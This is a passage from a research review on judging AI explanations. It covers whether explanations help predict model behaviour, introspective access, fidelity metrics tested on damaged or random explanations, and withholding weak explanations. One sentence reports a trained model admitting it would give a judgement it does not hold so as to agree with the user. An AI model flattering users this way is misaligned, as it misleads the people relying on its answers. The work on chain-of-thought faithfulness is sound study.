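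Karvonen and colleagues also found no privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of examples to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The experiment tested learned predictions, not explanations, so it doesn't directly contradict the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the wider evidence, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

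### Confidence, fluency and accuracy

Explanations can make people much more confident without making them much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Language models wrote some of the related questions. Others came from *pragmatic perturbations*, controlled changes based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"

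| Source of the related question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by 2 percentage points. With 100 questions of each type, that is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some explanations misled participants. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

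Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one. The simulators could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Improved accuracy in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people.

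Fluent wording doesn't guarantee a gain for simulators either. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict three models' answers to questions about a passage. An explanation stating which sentence of the passage had most influenced the answer, according to an attribution method, increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the attribution evidence as a more fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

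The explanations that models wrote after answering added 3 to 4 points, while the reasoning they wrote before answering added 18 to 24. This ranking doesn't hold in every study. Hong and Roth found little difference between the two in their first study, and Mayne and colleagues got better predictions from Qwen models' explanations than from their reasoning, which was about five times as long.

### When the simulator answers the question itself

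A strong simulator may ignore the explanation, work out the right answer to the related question, and predict that the model will give it. If the model is usually right, the simulator's predictions will usually be correct too, and the score will be a poor measure of the explanation.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this when it repeated and extended *ConSim* (2025), which uses simulators to test explanations of text classifiers. The simulator reads a task description, studies examples of the classifier's predictions with or without explanations, and then predicts its output for new texts. Poché and colleagues chose test texts so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct label for the text would therefore score 0.5.

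Simulators that saw only the task and the class names, and none of the classifier's predictions, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A score of 0.7 requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. For one classifier of professions, two explanation methods each scored 0.712, although one described the concept of a dentist with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth".

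Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations might have contained little useful information. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't write out any reasoning, so stronger ones might behave differently.

This objection is most serious for scores that report only the accuracy with the explanation. NSG subtracts the accuracy without it, so a simulator that ignores the explanation produces a score near 0, even if the explanation is good. Simulators ignoring explanations therefore can't account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. This might account for some of the August study's null result, but the trained explanations made the strongest simulators' predictions worse, so those simulators were not ignoring everything they were given.

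A simulator can also use the explanation to solve the question, which inflates the gain. In their second study, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama 3 and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models, so about three-quarters of the gain probably came from information about the passage. In both of the paper's examples, the reasoning discusses the subject of the related question, which makes the answer much easier to predict.

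Researchers have tried several ways to make simulators rely on what the explanation reveals about the model. *ConSim* replaces class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the simulator can't use common sense to choose one. Poché and colleagues defeated this with a dummy explanation that only names the predicted class. This reveals that "Class_0" means "surgeon", so the simulator can use common sense again. The dummy beat every real method, though it contains nothing about how the classifier works. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms would still reveal them. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the simulator's score.

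Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, select related questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the right answer, so the simulator predicts wrongly if it just solves the question itself. But these questions are not typical of the model's behaviour, and if there are only two options, a simulator that knew about the selection could always predict the opposite of its own answer. Even with this selection, the model's reasoning added only 1.5 points of prediction accuracy on two of the datasets before any training.

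The most informative of these controls is to use other models' explanations, as Mayne and colleagues did, because this measures how much of the gain is specific to the model. Poché and colleagues also recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several simulators, and extra test cases where the model is wrong. Their advice to use difficult tasks fits their results, since explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

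### Training models to be predictable

A developer can use simulators' scores of explanations to train a model to get higher scores. Hase and Potts reward reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answers to related questions. In one version, the original question includes a cue, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the related question omits it. Good reasoning should mention the cue only if it changed the answer.

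Training the model added about 35 points to a simulator's score for detecting the cue's influence. On one dataset, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, the trained model wrote that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, but that it would say otherwise to agree with the user.

The improvement was smaller for cues that argued against an answer, where the score rose only from 53 to 57. When the related questions were more varied, training improved prediction by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from changes in the model's answers, not from its reasoning. A model can therefore become easier to predict because it behaves more consistently, even if its explanations don't improve.

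Training a model on explanations can also teach it more than to imitate them. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models on fixed explanations of how an earlier version of the model, or a similar model, behaved. The trained models often explained their own current behaviour better than the behaviour described in the training examples. This happened when the examples stayed close enough to the model's changing behaviour.

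### Prediction without the real cause

An explanation can help someone predict a model's behavior and still give the wrong cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. If every related question had kept the show at the top, a reader who believed the popularity explanation would have predicted the model's choice perfectly.

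Taking related questions from real data can hide the same mistake. Suppose again that every customer has the same rating for income as for savings. If a model uses only savings but its explanation attributes a refusal to low income, the simulator will still predict every decision, because the two ratings never differ in the data.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish the accuracy of a model's report from its *grounding*, which requires the report to arise from the process it describes. They trained a language model to choose products for fictional characters whose preferences followed hidden weights, such as how much a washing machine's noise mattered relative to its price. They then asked the model to state those weights, which they had not trained it to do.

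Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair, and measured which internal parts mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern.

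This is evidence that the accurate reports and the choices shared a cause, which no simulator could have shown. But every accurate reporter was built on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so some of the difference may reflect other effects of longer training. A stronger test would change the parts of the model that drive its choices and check whether the reported weights change to match.

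## Testing the metrics against known answers

Atkinson and colleagues could check their model's reports because they had chosen its hidden weights. Someone who scores explanations of an ordinary model has no known answer to compare them with. If a fidelity metric gives one explanation 0.8 and another 0.6, the difference may come from the explanations or from a fault in the metric. Researchers have used people's ratings to test metrics for counterfactuals, but ratings can't show which of these is the cause, because a rater can't see what the model does.

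Researchers therefore construct cases where they know, or think they know, what the score should be.

| Test | What a sound metric should do | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage an explanation | score it below the original | the damage made it worse |
| Explain a transparent model | give the explanation a perfect score | the explanation read off the model answers the same question as the metric |
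| Score a random explanation | put it well below real ones | real explanations contain some information |
| Compare metrics for one property | rank explanations alike | the metrics measure the same thing and don't share an error |

### A ladder of damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer, who proposed rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanations, also tested their metric and five older ones on damaged explanations. They took the curves for SHAP, LIME, PDP and ALE, which show how the credit for a feature depends on its value, and made four damaged copies of each set. In three copies, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times each curve's spread. In the fourth, they shuffled the values along each curve, so the credit for earning £60,000 might go to someone earning £20,000.

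The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged copy, where guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Each rate covers 13 real datasets, four types of model, 20 ways of splitting the data and four explanation methods.

| Metric | Mean | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.980 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
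| Rebuilding the model (*R*²) | 0.967 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.346 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.324 | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

The gap between the top two metrics could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37), and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their metric is better than faithfulness correlation. The more important finding is that two widely used metrics at the bottom of the table usually gave the damaged explanation the better score.

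### Why damage can improve a score

Sparseness and complexity both measure how concentrated the credit is. Sparseness is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and should be high. Complexity is the entropy of the features' shares of the credit, and should be low. It ranges from 0, when one feature has all the credit, to the natural logarithm of the number of features, as *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes.

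Suppose a model relies equally on three features, so the correct attribution is (1, 1, 1). This attribution has a sparseness of 0 and a complexity of 1.10, the worst possible scores. If noise changes it to (2, 1, 0.5), sparseness rises to 0.29 and complexity falls to 0.96, so both scores improve although the explanation is now wrong. Selbæk and Hammer explain their result in the same way, saying that noise tends to inflate the credit of whichever feature it happens to favour. The result is a reason to object to benchmarks that list these metrics beside fidelity metrics as if a better score always meant a better explanation. Neither metric is meant to measure fidelity, so the result doesn't rule out using them to compare the length of two correct explanations.

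Infidelity is a fidelity metric, so its 0.347 on shuffled curves needs a different explanation. Selbæk and Hammer point out that infidelity mostly tests the size of the credits, which shuffling preserves. The toy lender's rejected applicant shows why, with SHAP values of −2 and +1 but model slopes of 2 and −1. Infidelity with small random perturbations tests whether the attribution predicts the effect of slight changes, which only the slopes do. With the perturbations that Selbæk and Hammer used, which have a standard deviation of 0.2, the slopes score 0 and a blank attribution of (0, 0) scores 0.2, which is better than the 0.8 for the correct SHAP values.

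The mismatches in sign cancel out over many applicants on both sides of the average, and infidelity depends mainly on the size of the credits. That alone would make intact and shuffled curves tie at about 0.5. The rate is probably lower because straight lines join the points of each curve. After a shuffle, high points sit next to low ones, so the credits read off between them are closer to zero, which improves the infidelity score. Added noise makes the credits larger, which would explain why infidelity detects it.

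The comparison favored faithfulness correlation, because Selbæk and Hammer computed it by setting features to their average values, and credits measured against the average predict the effect of exactly that change. The ladder therefore shows that infidelity with small perturbations is the wrong test for this kind of attribution, though it might do much better on gradients.

Selbæk and Hammer caution that their ladder may favour some metrics, because they damaged the curves and three of the six metrics use attributions derived from those curves. Damaging the attributions before turning them into curves could change the order of the metrics. They regard the failures as firmer evidence than the successes, since a metric that scores a shuffled explanation above the intact one can't be measuring fidelity.

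### What a low max-sensitivity shows

Max-sensitivity's rate hardly varies with the amount of damage. It detects jaggedness, because a small step along the feature changes the credit a lot on a noisy or shuffled curve. An explanation that never changes still gets a perfect 0, so if the ladder had included a flat line, it would have ranked above almost any intact explanation. The rate of 0.958 therefore shows that max-sensitivity can detect noise, but not that it can detect errors. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison of the four explanation methods, the max-sensitivity ranking had almost no correlation (0.035) with the ranking from rebuilding the model. Testers still use max-sensitivity widely. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, treats low values as a sign of robustness.

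Random explanations seem to expose the opposite fault. In *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover replaced both the explanations of images and the predictions with random numbers. Max-sensitivity was 0.011, hardly worse than the 0.000 for explanations of a decision tree, so they concluded that the metric was unreliable.

The formula should have given a far higher value. Two random maps of 128 × 128 pixels, with a standard deviation of 1, differ by about 181. Dividing 181 by the 16,384 pixels gives 0.011, so the software probably rescaled the result. The metric has no fixed maximum, so nobody can tell whether 0.011 is low without knowing the scores of random explanations under the same settings. A random explanation is therefore a useful reference point in any stability test, even if this experiment doesn't show what its researchers thought.

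### Models whose explanation is known

The same three researchers tested fidelity metrics on transparent models in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024). They trained decision trees on two sets of synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and the other with textured ones. A decision tree classifies an image by testing one pixel at a time, so anyone can see which pixels it used. The researchers scored each of those pixels by how much its test had helped to sort the training images, and treated the scores as a perfect explanation.

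| Metric | Score they expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (average drop in output) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

No metric gave a perfect score, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that none was reliable enough for real use. But the explanation they called perfect doesn't show what the metrics measure. Suppose a lender's decision tree tests savings first, then requires an income of £40,000 from people with large savings and £50,000 from everyone else. An applicant earning £30,000 is rejected whatever their savings, so a removal test should show that savings are irrelevant. The formula for the tree still assigns savings some importance, because testing them helped to sort other applicants.

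Some of the expected scores were also impossible to achieve. Region perturbation measures the average drop in output, and the correct outputs in these datasets go no higher than about 0.92, so the score couldn't be 1. Infidelity compares credits with changes in output, which are in different units here.

The comparison between backgrounds is better evidence. Blacking out pixels leaves an ordinary-looking image when the background is black but a strange one when it is textured, and faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 on the black background to 0.30 on the textured one. The two trees also differed, so the backgrounds may not account for the whole drop. These scores don't contradict the ladder, where faithfulness correlation did best, because a metric can reliably rank an explanation above its damaged copy even if neither scores 1.

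A later project derives the known answer from the model's behaviour. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use silhouettes of artificial birds built from parts such as beaks and wings. They measure a part's true importance by how much the classifier's output drops when they remove it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images stay within the training distribution.

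Even with a known answer, the ranking of explanation methods depended on the measure used. One measure captures how well a map separates important pixels from others, and a random map scores 0.5. LIME scored 0.93, while plain gradients scored 0.50 and Integrated Gradients 0.51. On a second measure, the overlap between the map and the true importances, LIME came last with 0.29, and both gradient methods scored 0.38.

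In a test on tabular data, gradients had an overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME. The test defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when that feature fell by a hundredth of its range. This is almost the definition of a slope, so the test favoured gradients. Answers found by removing one part at a time also have the duplication problem, so if a beak and a wing each identify the bird, both count as unimportant. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend synthetic tests as a complement to tests on real applications.

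A known answer may also be too coarse to catch mistakes. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines tests that treat a linear model's weights as the correct explanation but compare only their signs and rankings. Under these tests, a model with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 has the same correct answer as one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, although the latter model barely uses its second feature.

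### Whether the metrics agree with each other

When there is no known answer, testers can at least check whether metrics for the same property agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, did this for one classifier of small photographs. They scored four attribution methods, and an edge detector that ignores the classifier, in three ways:

- the average drop in output when removing the most important pixels first, where high is good
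- the same average when removing the least important pixels first, where low is good
- the correlation between each pixel's credit and the drop from removing that pixel alone, where high is good.

The last of these had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34 with the first, depending on the attribution method. The two orders of removal almost reversed the ranking of methods. SHAP and gradient × input did best when the most important pixels were removed first, while the edge detector was among the best when the least important were removed first. This is partly because SHAP and gradient × input can give pixels negative credit. The pixels they rank lowest are the ones that supposedly count against the predicted class, so the two orders test different claims.

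Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether a metric ranks the methods consistently from image to image. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same statistic and argues that a metric must be reliable to be valid, though reliability isn't enough. A low alpha is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a metric is bad, because the true ranking of the methods may vary between images. Because their results cover only one model and dataset, Tomsett and colleagues present them as an example of what can go wrong.

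Seven years later, agreement between metrics is still modest. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked four explanation methods within each test, the ranking from rebuilding the model had a correlation of 0.45 with the ranking from faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with the ranking from infidelity. Researchers who describe in words what a single neuron responds to have a similar problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds that they often use different metrics without a theoretical reason for the choice.

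Benchmarks make such comparisons easier but can leave out whole properties. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) points out that M4, a 2023 benchmark, measures fidelity but not robustness.

### One score or several

Averaging metrics doesn't remove their errors if several of them are wrong in the same direction. On the shuffled curves, three of the six metrics on the ladder usually rated the intact explanation better, and the other three usually rated the shuffled one better. A majority vote would typically be tied. Without Selbæk and Hammer's own metric, the shuffled explanation would win three to two.

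Separate scores show where the metrics conflict, but someone still has to interpret them. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, who found automated quality scores hard to interpret and verify. One said the most important issue was making sense of the score. The paper presents a tool for models that answer questions about images. The tool shows the distributions of three scores and lets users pick out cases where the scores disagree, then look at the image, the explanation and the evidence behind each score.

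In a study, 16 participants found more potentially faulty explanations and scores with this tool than with a spreadsheet-like display. Some preferred the simpler display for examining individual cases. The study supports keeping scores separate when people have time to investigate, though the additional suspected faults may not have been real.

Stumpf and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which criteria come first, since an explanation can rarely do well on all of them. For the rejected loan applicant, whether a higher income would lead to approval matters more than how concentrated the explanation's credit is.

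### Choosing settings that give the desired result

Picard and colleagues showed that changing the baseline value can change which explanation method scores best on a single metric. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient × input scored best if they replaced each pixel with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours. Seth and Sankarapu list adjusting such settings to get a desired result as one way to manipulate an evaluation, and note that this can also happen unintentionally.

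Each extra version of a test gives a method another chance to come first by luck. Suppose five methods are equally good and a researcher tries four independent versions. The chance that a particular method comes first at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Real versions aren't fully independent, so the chance with four is smaller, but a researcher who can choose the replacement value, order of removal and number of pixels has far more than four versions to try.

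Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Researchers would state the choices that have to match before two methods are comparable, such as the baseline value and the rule for absent features. For methods that pass a quantity back through the network's layers, researchers would also state what that quantity is.

Metrics need the same disclosure. Selbæk and Hammer, for example, state that their faithfulness correlation used 50 random subsets covering 30% of the features, and that they kept the default settings from the original papers. Keeping the defaults rules out tuning, but the infidelity result shows that a default can still be wrong for a particular kind of explanation. A checklist also can't reveal which versions a researcher tried and left out, unless the researcher fixes the plan in advance, as Mahale did for circuits.

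### Withholding poor explanations

A system could withhold a low-scoring explanation instead of reporting the score. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model also withhold its prediction and pass the case to a person. The proposed method, REX, trains a second classifier to recognise low-quality explanations. This classifier takes as input the attributions and two computed scores, one for fidelity and one for whether the same prediction can get conflicting explanations.

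In the main experiments, an explanation counted as good only if it avoided the worst 10% on each score and matched a list of features that ought to matter. Because this rule doesn't average the criteria, a high score on one can't make up for failing another.

On five datasets, the probability that REX rated a random good explanation above a random poor one ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Model confidence is the usual basis for deciding when a model should abstain, but on sleep recordings, ranking explanations by confidence gave a probability of only 0.24, compared with 0.77 for REX. A value below 0.5 means poor explanations tended to accompany the more confident predictions.

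These figures partly reflect the design, because the two scores that REX receives also helped to determine the labels. They show that REX can learn a rule for quality, but they don't test whether the rule is right. If the rule had required high sparseness, REX would have learned to withhold many correct explanations. To test REX on human judgments, Stradiotti and colleagues also collected 1,050 explanations with five annotations each, and report that REX outperformed the alternatives there too.

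Requiring explanations to look right to people has another drawback, because it would reject a correct explanation of the classifier that recognises huskies by snow. Withholding that classifier's prediction protects the user, who shouldn't rely on it. But the developer needs to see the explanation, so the system should keep a record of what it withholds.
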